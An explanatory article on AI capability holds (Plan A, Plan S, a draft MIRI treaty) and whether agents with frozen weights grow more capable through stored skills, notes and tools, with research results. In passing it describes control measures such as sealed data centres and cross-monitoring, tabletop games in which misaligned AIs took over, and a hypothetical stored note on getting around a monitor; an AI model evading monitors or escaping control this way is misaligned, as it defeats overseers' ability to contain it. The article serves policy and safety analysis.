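# Capability gains from accumulated tools, memory and knowledge bases during a hold on AI capability

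## What a capability hold is and what agents can still accumulate under one

A capability hold is a rule or agreement that keeps frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, at or below a set level of capability for a period. Its supporters want time for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend and to check that they do. No international hold is in force, but the idea has entered ordinary policy debate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking that governments have the ability to slow AI development. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

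Existing AI systems can keep running during a hold. Some of the best-known proposals would run very large numbers of them for years, because the purpose of the hold is to use their work. As they work, these systems write code, documentation and notes on what succeeded and what failed, all of which they can read later. A system might therefore become more capable during a hold even though nobody has trained a new model, and it is not obvious whether the hold would then still be in effect.

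### The parts of an agent

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets these numbers, and the weights are *frozen* as long as nobody changes them afterwards. A developer can copy the trained model to a thousand machines and run identical copies. A chatbot with frozen weights can answer a million people in a day without its weights changing.

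The *context* is the text a model reads when it produces an answer, such as a user's question, a contract the user has pasted in and the conversation so far. A model with frozen weights carries nothing from one task to the next unless a person or a program puts it in the context. Something similar holds within a single long task. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, Kokotajlo compares a model deep in a chain of reasoning to a person who writes a note, forgets the thought behind it, and later stumbles on the note.

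A *harness* is the code that turns a model into an *agent* by giving it tools, managing its context and running it in a loop. In programming, for instance, the harness lets the model edit a file, runs the tests, adds any error messages to the context and calls the model again, repeating these steps until the tests pass.

Agents can also keep *skill files*, which are stored documents that each contain instructions for one kind of task, often with scripts attached. A skill file might contain steps for turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet, the script that does so, and a warning about a date format that the script misreads. The *store* is everything an agent has written and keeps between tasks, including its skill files, notes, code libraries, documentation and logs. For the invoice agent, the store could be a shared folder with forty skill files and a record of last month's mistakes.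 *Retrieval* means selecting items from the store and putting them in the context. When a new batch of invoices arrives, the agent searches the folder for "invoice" and the harness adds the right skill file to what the model reads.

*Accumulation* is the growth of a store while the weights stay frozen. In *continual learning*, a developer updates the weights from the model's experience after release. *Effective capability* is what the model, harness, store and computing power can do together, rather than what the model can do alone.

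### Plan A and Plan S

The most detailed proposal for a hold is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario from July 2026 with the subtitle *Plan A*. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence (AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper) arrives in 2040 under the plan, compared with 2030 without government action. Axios, in *First look* (2026), described the core of the proposal as a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that its authors put the chance that governments will do something like it at 5% to 20%.

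The hold in Plan A comes in stages. First the two countries declare their computing hardware and the whole world pauses new training runs, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. Inspectors would probably enforce the pause by verifying that data centres only run existing models. After negotiations, training resumes under joint supervision. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, describes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) a moving ceiling on capability that both countries raise together at the same rate. Around 2035 they stop raising it. By then, models have reached a level the scenario's authors call "top-expert-dominating", which Kokotajlo explains as an AI exactly as good as a top human expert at basically every profession. The pause at that level lasts until about 2040, and governments could extend it if the alignment problem were still unsolved.

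The hold fixes only the AIs' capability level, so the number of copies keeps rising as factories make more chips. Kokotajlo puts the natural rate at one or two doublings a year, and in the scenario governments cap it at about one. Alexander describes billions of expert-level AIs working on alignment, for a total of tens of billions of researcher-years. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), Tom Davidson calculates from the project's own figures that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about a hundredfold again by 2040.

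Software is more tightly controlled, since the deal pauses its progress from about 2030. Companies may keep researching new algorithms but must publish them, and the Consortium, the body through which the treaty states act together, decides which ones are too dangerous to use. These controls are aimed at better ways of building models. A library of scripts that agents write for their own daily work is also software, but it is more basic and does not clearly fit this category.

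Kokotajlo would hold AI at so high a level because he considers it a "sweet spot". He thinks AI of that strength is weak enough for people to control with fairly ordinary techniques, yet strong enough to transform the economy and do research. He doubts that human researchers alone would solve alignment in a decade, but thinks a billion honest, human-level AI researchers running at a hundred times human speed might do it in a few years. He also draws on the project's tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments, companies and AIs. In one exercise, the players restricted computing power so severely that few people could work with the AIs and the AIs could do little alignment research. A couple of years later safety had barely advanced, a new administration dropped the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Something similar happened in roughly two of about ten games that started from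 a Plan A deal. These games are weak evidence for the plan because its own authors ran them, but they illustrate the worry that a hold could last for years with little progress if the AI it allows is too limited to be useful.

The danger of holding too high is easier to see. Alexander says that the safety case for the long pause rests mainly on *control*, which means making sure that AIs cannot do serious harm even if they want to. The AIs work in sealed data centres, and AIs from other companies and countries watch all their actions. Researchers also build some deliberately misaligned models under strict conditions and check that these cannot hack or manipulate people well enough to escape. Alexander grants that none of these measures would contain a superintelligence. They are designed for a certain level of ability, so the pause is safe only while the AIs stay near that level.

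Plan S, for "shutdown", reverses the order. In the version that the AI Futures Project's authors find most sympathetic, the world halts capability first, for at least three to five years, and afterwards climbs towards expert-level AI and superintelligence more slowly than under Plan A. Kokotajlo described the halt to 80,000 Hours as one in which existing AIs keep running and new data centres may go up to serve them, while nobody may create new AIs. He expects that even such a halt would bring changes on the scale of the internet over two decades, partly because people have barely begun to explore the "scaffolding and software" that they could build on existing models. (Scaffolding is another word for a harness.)

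Plan S is described both as a halt on capability and as a ban on new models. These are the same only if new models are the only source of new capability.

Eli Lifland, another co-author, prefers Plan A because he doubts that any deal will last. He estimates, with wide error bars, a risk of roughly 35% to 40% that it dissolves or loses most of its effect within five years. If the deal dissolved after three years under Plan A, the world would have had three years of work from steadily better AIs on alignment and on improving human decisions, and would have studied systems closer to the point where they could take over. Under Plan S it would have had the same three years but much less work from its AIs. Lifland also suspects that Plan S would break down sooner, since the better AIs under Plan A could help develop the technology that keeps a deal stable. He concedes that the opening pause of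 Plan S is simpler and harder to get wrong, and that Plan A carries more risk of a catastrophe from scaling too fast. If the risk of collapse were very low, he would rate the two plans about equal, with Plan S possibly ahead.

Some supporters of Plan S dispute the premise about useful work. In their experience, alignment research is not held back by a lack of the things AIs can do now or will soon do well, so they think going closer to the dangerous level would help little. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the authors as saying that the choice depends on the same two points: how stable the deal is, and whether scaling to more capable AIs early on is both safe and helpful.

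In his comparison, Lifland assumes that AIs under Plan S do much less useful work because they stay weaker. How much weaker they stay is also unknown, and it depends partly on what several years of accumulated tools, memory and knowledge bases can add to a model that is not retrained.

### Six months of work on one frozen model

Suppose a laboratory under a hold gives a team of agents, all copies of one permitted model, six months to run alignment experiments on lie detection. The agents take small existing models, record the numbers computed inside them as they answer questions, and look for patterns that show when a model gives an answer it has grounds to treat as false. On day 1 the laboratory freezes the agents' weights and gives an inspector a digital fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single number in the file. It also keeps the harness,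 the number of copies and the computing budget fixed, so that only the agents' store of tools, memory and knowledge bases can grow.

The store is empty at the start. An agent running an experiment has its instructions, publicly available software, and what the model learned in training. It writes its own code to load a small model, collect the recordings and score the results. Then it saves the parts worth keeping.

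By day 180 the team has a tested code library that does in one command what took several hundred lines of new code in the first week. It has a wiki of findings, such as the fact that one detector works on short answers but fails on long ones. Hundreds of skill files cover recurring jobs, from preparing a set of questions to checking a surprising result. The team also keeps a log of failures. On day 12, for example, an agent reported a perfect detection score, and another agent traced it to a bug that had let test questions into the data used to fit the detector. An agent planning a similar experiment on day 150 can look up that entry before it begins.

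The model's fingerprint on day 180 still matches the one the inspector holds. With the store disconnected, the model would answer a question as it would have on day 1, apart from random variation in its choice of words. It can't take in more text at once or run faster than before. But the material available to the agents has changed, and retrieval changes what the model reads before it acts. If an engineer copies the store to a second laboratory with the same model, that laboratory can start where the first one stopped. The long pause in Plan A would last about ten times as long as this project and have a vastly larger workforce.

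Whether such a team becomes more capable has to be measured, since a large store could save the agents weeks of work or slow them down with stale and mistaken notes. Experiments can't settle whether a gain in capability would breach the hold, because that depends on what the parties agreed to limit, or should have agreed to limit. A person can consistently believe that the team has become more capable and that the laboratory has not breached the hold.

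People discussing Plan A online have disagreed about whether capable AIs can safely be left running. One commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement was content to keep widely deployed models running because they would probably not contribute to a loss of control, however people combined or configured them. Mitchell Porter, commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, did not believe that millions of expert-level AIs could work for years without producing superintelligence long before 2040. Someone replied by citing the regulation of legal AI research and the monitoring of running models. These are intuitions, and none is specifically about stored notes and tools, but the disagreement about accumulation is similar.

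The *weights rule* is the position that only changes to a model's weights can breach a hold. The *system rule* is the position that a hold fails when effective capability passes the limit, whatever the cause. Under the weights rule, the inspector can clear the team on day 180 by comparing two fingerprints, while the system rule requires the inspector to find out what the team can now do.

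## How an agent with frozen weights learns from its own work

If the laboratory's agents do better on day 180 than on day 1, the cause must be the store, since the laboratory has kept everything else fixed. The idea that an agent can improve by writing material for itself to use later dates from 2023. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, an agent that fails at a task writes a short comment on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes Reflexion as one of the earliest and most influential systems to store something more general than a raw record of events. Voyager, by Wang and colleagues, is an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Once its code for a job works, it saves the code in a library and can call it again later.

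*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) reviews 124 papers on agents that build libraries of this kind. Two of the papers date from 2023 and 103 from the first five months of 2026. Li places Voyager among the simplest designs because it adds and refines skills but has no step for removing them. Many newer systems also check, merge and delete stored skills.

### The loop in Memento-Skills

*Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose store is a set of skill folders. Each folder holds a written specification, prompts and helper scripts. The agent starts with five basic skills, such as searching the web and running terminal commands, and follows the same loop for every task.

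The agent first combines the task with any general tips it has saved from earlier failures. A *router*, a small separate program that ranks skills, then picks the skill that seems to fit best. If none fits, the agent can write a new one. The frozen model does the task with the chosen or new skill in its context. A judge then compares the answer with the correct one and explains its verdict. Finally, the agent rewrites what it has stored.

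Most of the learning happens in that last step. Every skill has a utility score, the share of its uses that ended in success. After a correct answer, the agent only updates the score. After a wrong answer, it also saves a new tip, and a language model reads the full record of the attempt to find the skill most responsible for the error. If that skill has failed often enough, the agent rebuilds it or writes a different one. Otherwise it edits the existing files, for instance by adding a check for the mistake it just made. It then runs the edited skill on a small made-up test case and restores the old version if the test fails. It can then retry the question with the new skill, up to a set number of times.

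The judge in these experiments has an answer key, which agents doing open-ended research would often lack. In the lie-detection project, an agent can still score a detector on statements whose truth is already known, and it can tell without a judge that a script has crashed. It is much harder to judge whether a finding is important or a line of work is worth another month, so the loop should work less well for lessons about such choices.

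### Why the agent changes when the model does not

Zhou and colleagues take a formula for the agent's behaviour from an earlier theoretical paper, Memento 2:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c), summed over every item c in M

Here s is the current situation, a is a possible action, M is the store and c is one item in it. Retrieval selects item c with probability μ(c | s, M), and the frozen model takes action a after reading c with probability p(a | s, c). Multiplying these two probabilities and summing over all items gives π(a | s, M), the agent's *policy*, which is the probability that the agent as a whole takes action a.

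The model's weights appear only in p, so if they are frozen, the same situation and text always give the same probabilities. But the store determines which texts the model can receive, and it affects μ because each new item can be selected in place of an old one.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent in the lie-detection team has to keep its test questions separate from the data it uses to fit a detector. On day 1 the store holds only a general guide to running experiments, and a model that reads the guide separates the data correctly 30% of the time. Later an agent adds a note about the bug from day 12, and a model that reads the note succeeds 90% of the time. If retrieval picks the note in 80% of cases and the guide in the rest, the agent's success rate rises from 30% to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. The model would have done just as well on day 1 if it had been given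 the note.

The policy is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the result of its best single item. Perfect retrieval would bring this agent to 90%, and going higher would require a better note. Harmful notes can lower the average. If the second item had been a mistaken note that left the model with a 10% success rate, and the agent had retrieved it half the time, its success rate would have dropped from 30% to 20%.

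An agent's actions also change what it will later read. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the memory store as part of the agent's situation, so that writing a note is one of the effects of acting. This lets them treat the loop as reinforcement learning, the method of learning from trial and reward, except that the agent edits files instead of weights. Memento 2 includes a theorem that, if rewards are bounded and later rewards count for less than immediate ones, a certain learning procedure converges on the best policy for choosing which stored items to retrieve. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any of those items are good.

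### Results on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam

The experiments used Gemini-3.1-Flash as the frozen model and drew on two sets of questions. GAIA (General AI Assistants) contains practical questions that require web browsing, other tools and several steps of reasoning. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-written questions from eight academic subjects. The agent built up its store on training questions and was then tested on questions it had not seen. Zhou and colleagues compared the agent with a version that also retrieved skills and collected feedback but never rewrote a skill or created one in response to a failure.

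| | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 100 | 788 |
| Test questions | 65 | 342 |
| Skills after training (from 5) | 41 | 235 |
| Test accuracy without rewriting | 52.3% | 17.9% |
| Test accuracy with rewriting | 66.0% | 38.7% |

The gains are 13.7 percentage points on GAIA and 20.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, which the paper's abstract reports as relative improvements of 26.2% and 116.2%. The GAIA figure is a rough estimate because it amounts to about nine questions, compared with about seventy on Humanity's Last Exam.

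Accuracy on the training questions rose further, from 65.1% to 91.6% on GAIA and from 30.8% to 54.5% on the exam, but there the agent was retrying questions after learning that it had got them wrong. The test results are therefore a better guide to what it could carry over to new work. On GAIA it carried over little, because most of the skills it had improved in training didn't fit any test question closely enough to be used. On the exam, a skill refined on one biology question often helped with another. A store of this kind therefore seems to help most where similar tasks recur, as in a laboratory that runs variations on one experiment for six months.

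Memento-Skills is a borderline case of a frozen system because Zhou and colleagues trained one part of it, the router. They trained this model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, on made-up requests paired with the right skills. The training had a modest effect. The router ranked the right skill first for 60% of test requests, compared with 54% before training, and the agent's success rate on whole tasks rose from 79% to 80%.

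### What agents keep, and how each kind helps

Some of what an agent stores is plain fact. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) gives the example of a note that a project depends on fixed versions of its software packages. Stored facts help when the model would have acted correctly if it had known them. They matter most when they describe things that did not exist when developers trained the model, such as the layout of a particular laboratory's data. When many agents read the same facts, they are also less likely to repeat each other's work or reach contradictory conclusions.

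Records of past attempts preserve more detail. An agent can look up a similar case, see which actions led to which outcome, and imitate or avoid them. But the records are long, and the model has to read the whole record and work out what it implies each time. *Memento* (2025), the predecessor of Memento-Skills, stored such records and worked best with a small, curated set.

A procedure records a method without the account of what happened when the agent used it. For example, it might say to fit the detector on one half of the questions, test it on the other half, and stop if the score is perfect. *HYPERSKILL* (Xu, Yang and Huang, 2026) extracts procedures from successes and warnings from failures, and links both to the kinds of subtask in which they came up. In MUSE-Autoskill, every skill has a notes file where agents add known failure modes and quirks of the input. Procedures are also short.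 In an experiment in *Skill-Pro* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a store of raw records took up about 116,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read), while a store of procedures took up 816.

With an executable tool, the agent calls a script instead of carrying out the steps itself. The script does the same thing every time, which removes many chances for error. It is also easier to test than written advice, because the agent can run it on an input whose correct output is known. However, tools are less flexible than advice. A script that loads one model's recordings may be useless for a model that stores them in another format, while a written explanation might still help.

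Reviewed knowledge pages bring together material from many sources. In early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed an "LLM Wiki". *Knowledge Compounding* (2026) describes it as a system in which an agent reads the raw documents once, compiles them into linked pages, and consults those pages from then on. *Beyond Memory* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary retrieval, which searches a pile of documents that nobody cross-references or keeps up to date. The system in *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) checks the structure and content of every update to its wiki and records the errors it finds in an "Error Book", which guides repairs. Some systems replace claims that turn out to be wrong, while *Beyond Memory* keeps failed paths on the page so that later readers can see what has been tried.

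Every form of memory except the raw record involves condensing, which can lose information. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven memory systems with a simple search over unprocessed text. On LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, all eleven scored lower than a two-round search with each of the three models tested. Sometimes the system had left the relevant fact out of its notes. In other cases it had kept the fact but split it across several entries, mixed it with unrelated material or reworded it so that a search no longer found it. Letting the systems search the original text as well recovered much of the loss. One system, SimpleMem, rose from 73.6% to 82.8%.

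Many of these questions only require recall, which favours raw text. When He and colleagues studied agents that reuse experience from earlier tasks, the results were mixed. Distilled strategies could beat raw records on web tasks, but several memory methods fell behind on tool-calling tasks. The lie-detection team would do well to write the lesson from day 12 into a skill file and keep the original log.

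### How agents test items and remove bad ones

A bad note can mislead every agent that reads it, so most recent systems test an item before storing it. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026), which builds skills for scientific work, runs each candidate skill to check that it works as described. It tests skills that depend on infrastructure, such as a computing cluster, on that infrastructure, and uses synthetic data when live resources are too costly or unstable. Such tests catch broken code. Li points out that they are precise but narrow, because a script that passes one test may still be wrong for the next job.

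Mi and colleagues use a more elaborate gate. A skill in their system is a short text with a condition for starting, a list of steps and a condition for stopping. After a batch of attempts, a language model reads the records and suggests changes to each of these parts. It then combines the suggestions that recur and drafts several new versions of the skill. The gate scores every draft against the attempts already on record, without running any new ones. For each recorded action it calculates a ratio:

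ρ = p(a | s, new skill) / p(a | s, old skill)

A ratio above 1 means the new text makes the model more likely to take that action again. The gate multiplies each ratio by the action's *advantage*, which measures how much better than usual things went afterward, and averages the results. A cap limits how much any single large change can affect the score. The best draft enters the store if its score is above zero.

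Suppose a record contains one action with an advantage of +1 and one with −1. A draft that makes the good action 1.1 times as likely and the bad one 0.8 times as likely scores (1.1 − 0.8) / 2 = 0.15 and passes. A draft with the opposite effect scores −0.15, and the gate rejects it. Reusing old data saves compute, but it also means the method can't measure the value of a good move that no agent has yet tried.

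Mi and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Their agent used the small model Gemma-2-9B to play Mastermind, a code-breaking game. Its average score was 0.388 with no skills, 0.482 with a starting set of skills that it never revised, and 0.606 with the full system. The average fell to 0.453 without the gate, and to 0.439 with the gate but a rule that deleted the oldest skills first. Scores varied widely between games, so the small differences may be chance, but neither weakened version showed a benefit over never revising the starting skills. The model and the method of selecting skills stayed fixed, so the improvement from 0.482 to 0.606 came only from changes to the text of the skills.

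The system also did well outside Mastermind. On ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks in text, it succeeded in 91% of unfamiliar settings, against 64% for the best method without a store. A rival system that stores workflows reached 90%, so the advantage over other kinds of store was much smaller on ALFWorld.

A gate can also test a whole library at once. In *VeriHarness* (2026), which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to check other agents' work, a revised skill library replaces the current one only if it does at least as well on the same development tasks. *MemSkill* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026) keeps a snapshot of the best set of skills so far and returns to it when an update makes results worse. Testing the whole library can catch a new skill that works on its own but interferes with the others.

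An item that passes a test can later stop being useful. Mi and colleagues give every skill a running score, based on how much better than average the agent does while using it. They delete duplicates and skills whose score falls to zero or below, then remove the lowest scorers if the store is still too full. Since the average rises as the agent improves, a skill that was once above average can later fall below it. Xu and colleagues remove items that agents have retrieved many times with little success. *Skill-V* (2026) treats stored skills as claims that new experience can refute, and revises a skill when the evidence shows that it applies in fewer situations than described.

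In an experiment Li cites, researchers switched off pruning and merging in a travel-planning agent called AutoRefine. Its store grew to 4.5 times the size, and its score for how much of the store it used fell from 0.71 to 0.08. The share of travel plans that met the requirements fell from 35.6% to 31.1%.

### Small improvements over a long task

Many stored fixes are minor, such as a warning about a date format or a script that avoids a common bug, but they can have a large effect on long tasks. For example, in a 20-step task where errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of success (0.95²⁰). If stored fixes raise each step to 98%, that chance rises to about 67% (0.98²⁰). With 100 steps, the same fixes would raise it from about 0.6% to 13%.

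The size of this gain depends heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently. If an agent instead got either every step right or every step wrong, the same fixes would raise the success rate only from 95% to 98%. Real tasks lie somewhere between these cases. Agents can also notice a failed step and repeat it, so the starting figure of 36% is too low for any job where mistakes are easy to spot. Small losses also compound, so mistaken notes that lowered each step's success rate from 95% to 93% would cut success on the 20-step task from 36% to about 23%.

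### What a store cannot supply

The theory behind Memento-Skills includes a limit on how far an agent can fall short of the best possible policy:

shortfall ≤ 2R / (1 − γ)² × (ε(r) + δ)

R is the largest reward available at any step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. The two terms in the last bracket, ε(r) and δ, matter more. The distance r is the farthest a new task can be from the nearest item in the store, and ε(r) is the error the model makes when it applies an item to a task that far away. The term δ is the error from retrieving the wrong item. Zhou and colleagues conclude that there are three ways to improve such an agent: a stronger model, more experience or better retrieval. A ban on new models rules out the stronger model but still allows the agent to gain experience and improve its retrieval.

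More experience shortens the distance r, but a model may fail even when it has exactly the right instructions. Suppose the model gets one step of the 20-step task right only 10% of the time, whatever it reads. Then it can't complete the whole task more than 10% of the time, however good its notes on the other nineteen steps are.

He and colleagues measured a mild version of this problem by giving models the passages that contained the evidence, so the models didn't have to search for it. On LongMemEval, the small Qwen3.5-4B still got 27% of the questions wrong, the larger Qwen3.6-27B got 15% wrong, and GPT-5.6 Luna, on a low reasoning setting, got 7% wrong. On PersonaMem-v2, which tests whether models can infer what a user would prefer, their error rates were 41%, 27% and 30%, respectively. The questions in both benchmarks are about chat histories. It is harder to explain in a note how to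 design a new kind of experiment, and a model that can't design one may not be able to follow another agent's explanation.

Tools compensate for some of these gaps. For example, a model that is poor at arithmetic can call a calculator. But if the permitted models can't build a tool and no human has built it, another year of accumulation won't necessarily produce it.

Retrieval adds errors. On PersonaMem-v2, Qwen3.6-27B scored 73% when given the right passages and 49% when it had to search for them in two rounds. The problem can get worse as a store grows. In a controlled test that Li reports, an agent choosing from a flat list picked the right skill 92% of the time with 64 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. Sorting skills into a hierarchy lets a library grow larger before accuracy drops, although Li finds no evidence that any method removes the problem in general. A team with several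 hundred skill files, like the one in the lie-detection project, would already have enough skills for this loss of accuracy to matter.

An agent also can't read everything instead of searching. Six months of logs would not fit in most models' contexts, and models make errors on long texts even when they fit. Qwen3.6-27B answered 68% of LongMemEval questions correctly when given the complete chat history, 81% when it searched the history, and 85% when given only the relevant passages. To draw a conclusion from hundreds of experiments at once, an agent therefore has to work from summaries, and whoever writes them has to guess which details a later agent will need.

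## The view that only changes to the weights breach a hold

The clearest written version of the weights rule is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes fifteen articles for the United States and China to adopt first, and gives reasons for each. The halt could last for decades, and people could keep using existing models throughout, so agents would have plenty of time to build up their stores of tools, memories and knowledge.

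### What the draft treaty limits

Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters (its weights). Pre-training is the first such run for a new model, and post-training is any later one. If a model existed before the treaty, all further training counts as post-training. The article's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" covers model designs, data and training algorithms, but excludes methods "that do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting".

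An agent that writes a skill file and retrieves it a week later changes only what the model reads, as prompting does, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Article IV sets its limits in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
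| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Running an existing model with any store | No limit under Article IV |

The separate limit on post-training exists because of older models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Developers have released the weights of many of them, so a treaty couldn't stop people from using them, but it could stop large modifications. Small weight updates would remain legal.

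The lie-detection team could work under these rules for six months or ten years without filing a report. Fitting its small detectors takes far less than 10²² FLOP, and the rest of its work only involves running a frozen model.

Limits on computation would become less effective if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with less of it, so Article VIII restricts research too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Article VIII has two versions. The one on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts research that improves "the methods used to create frontier models", the term that leaves out prompting. The one in the MIRI report refers to methods for training general-purpose AI systems. Under either wording, a researcher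 who invents a better way for agents to test and prune their skill files seems free to publish it.

In their notes on Article VIII, however, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover all research that might increase AI capabilities, including advances in the algorithms used in inference (running a trained model). A better system for retrieving and revising an agent's notes could well be such an advance. The treaty's technical body could settle whether it is, since that body may redraw the boundaries of restricted research. Even on this broad reading, the article would restrict research on how agents accumulate knowledge, but it would not stop an agent from writing down what it learned about a bug.

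Scher and colleagues do not claim that training is the only source of danger. They would prefer to limit training according to what the resulting system can do, but they use computation as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a system's capabilities before training it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that testing after training may be too late, because a dangerous AI may be impossible to contain once it exists.

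The notes on Article XIII come closest to addressing accumulation. They give the technical body a reason to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better. However, the article lets that body require tests only of models from declared training under the treaty. An older model with a growing store would fall outside the article unless someone also trained the model further.

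### The case for the weights rule

MIRI's documents contain part of an argument for leaving stores unrestricted, and the rest is a reconstruction. The full argument would be that inspectors can detect and count large training runs, but not improvements to text files. People can read, copy and delete a store, but nobody can read a model's weights to see what it has learned. The frozen model limits how much any store can add, and tools and notes are the work that the hold exists to make possible. On this argument, a hold should restrict changes to weights and let agents write freely to their stores.

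MIRI says that training can be counted and that weights can't be read, and it wants to preserve the use of existing models. It doesn't make the corresponding claims about stores of tools, memory and knowledge, which are reconstructions.

### Counting training runs

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so its treaty works mainly through hardware, which a few companies make. Owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility. Under optimistic assumptions, 16 of these chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster is a poor way to break the ban.

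Training also requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, at least with the algorithms of 2025. Inspectors could fit slow cables that let a data centre run models but not train them. No cable could block accumulation while still allowing ordinary use, because an agent writing a skill file uses the chips in the same way as an agent answering a customer.

The difference is real, but it's easy to overstate how well inspectors could check training. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips. In June 2026, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* was still recommending what researchers should build so that rival states could check each other's data centres.

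Stores are also less hidden than the argument implies. Scher and colleagues suggest that operators declare what their chips are doing and that inspectors rerun some of the work to check these declarations. To reproduce an agent's answer, an inspector would need everything the model read, including any notes it retrieved. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists a system's uses at inference time and its capability test results among the things that verification could cover.

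Inspectors in a declared facility could see much of a store, but they would have no measure like FLOP for estimating roughly how much it matters. Counting files or words wouldn't work, since a few hundred words of well-tested procedure can help an agent more than a long archive of logs. Inspectors could test the agents instead, but that takes more work than reading a meter and leaves more room for dispute.

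### Reading and deleting a store

Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. Nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give it a particular goal either. A skill file is much easier to inspect and remove. If an inspector finds one that explains how to get around a monitor, the laboratory can delete it so that agents can no longer retrieve it. If the whole store looks dangerous, the laboratory can disconnect it and go back to the model it had on day 1.

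A developer can also undo training by returning to an older copy of the weights. But with a store, people can see what has changed and remove one item without losing the rest.

This advantage shrinks as the store grows. One person could read the lie-detection team's few hundred skill files in a week or two, but nobody could read everything that billions of agents would write under Plan A. Other AIs would have to do most of the reading, and people would need to trust those AIs' judgment.

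Reading a note also doesn't reveal what a model will do with it. In the earlier invented example, a careful reader could confirm that the note's advice was correct, but would have to run the agent to discover that the note tripled its success rate. Judging a thousand notes is even harder, because an agent might combine notes that are each harmless on their own.

Copying can also make a store more dangerous. Six months of notes and code might fit on a memory stick, and someone could use them with a model whose weights are already public, even after the original was deleted.

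If inspectors can read stores, that is a reason to have them do so, not a reason to exempt stores from the hold. The argument from readability also weakens the argument from verifiability, because a rule about stores is easier to enforce when inspectors can easily understand the stores.

### How far the model limits the gains

The earlier formula for an agent's behaviour somewhat supports the idea of a ceiling, since an agent can do no better than its frozen model does with the best item in the store. The best evidence in MIRI's own work is about how much a model gains from more computing time when it answers, which is a related question.

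Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rapid growth in inference computing would "derail" governance based on training thresholds. He worried that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested this idea by comparing benchmark scores with the number of tokens that models used.

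Scores levelled off as models used more tokens, and models with more training scored higher at every token budget. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one group of models needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%. Models with ten times as much training needed 111,300, about a fourteenth as many. (The study's headline figure of 1.4 orders of magnitude would make the ratio about 25.) If matching each tenfold increase in training took fourteen times as many tokens, matching the jump that Ord feared would take nearly 3,000 times as many, and scores would probably stop rising long before that.

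Extra tokens also helped larger models more than smaller ones on some hard tasks. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much from them as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. On another benchmark, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain useful, but whoever sets them should allow for gains from inference.

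These results apply only loosely to a store. More tokens give a model longer to work on a question, while a store gives it information that it might never have worked out in that time. The study also leaves out repeated sampling and filtering, in which a model makes many attempts and keeps the best. This is the kind of inference most like accumulation, in which agents also try many approaches and keep what works.

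Even if a ceiling exists, it may be higher than the hold is meant to allow. MIRI sets its thresholds well below the frontier because nobody knows how much computation it takes to create a dangerous AI. This leaves a safety margin for new models, but the treaty lets people keep using older models above the thresholds. A laboratory planning years of work would naturally choose the strongest of these, so its store of tools and knowledge would build on a model that the safety margin doesn't cover.

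One commenter on Plan A made an empirical claim of this kind. They thought that widely deployed models would probably stay safe in any combination, but acknowledged that they might have missed something.

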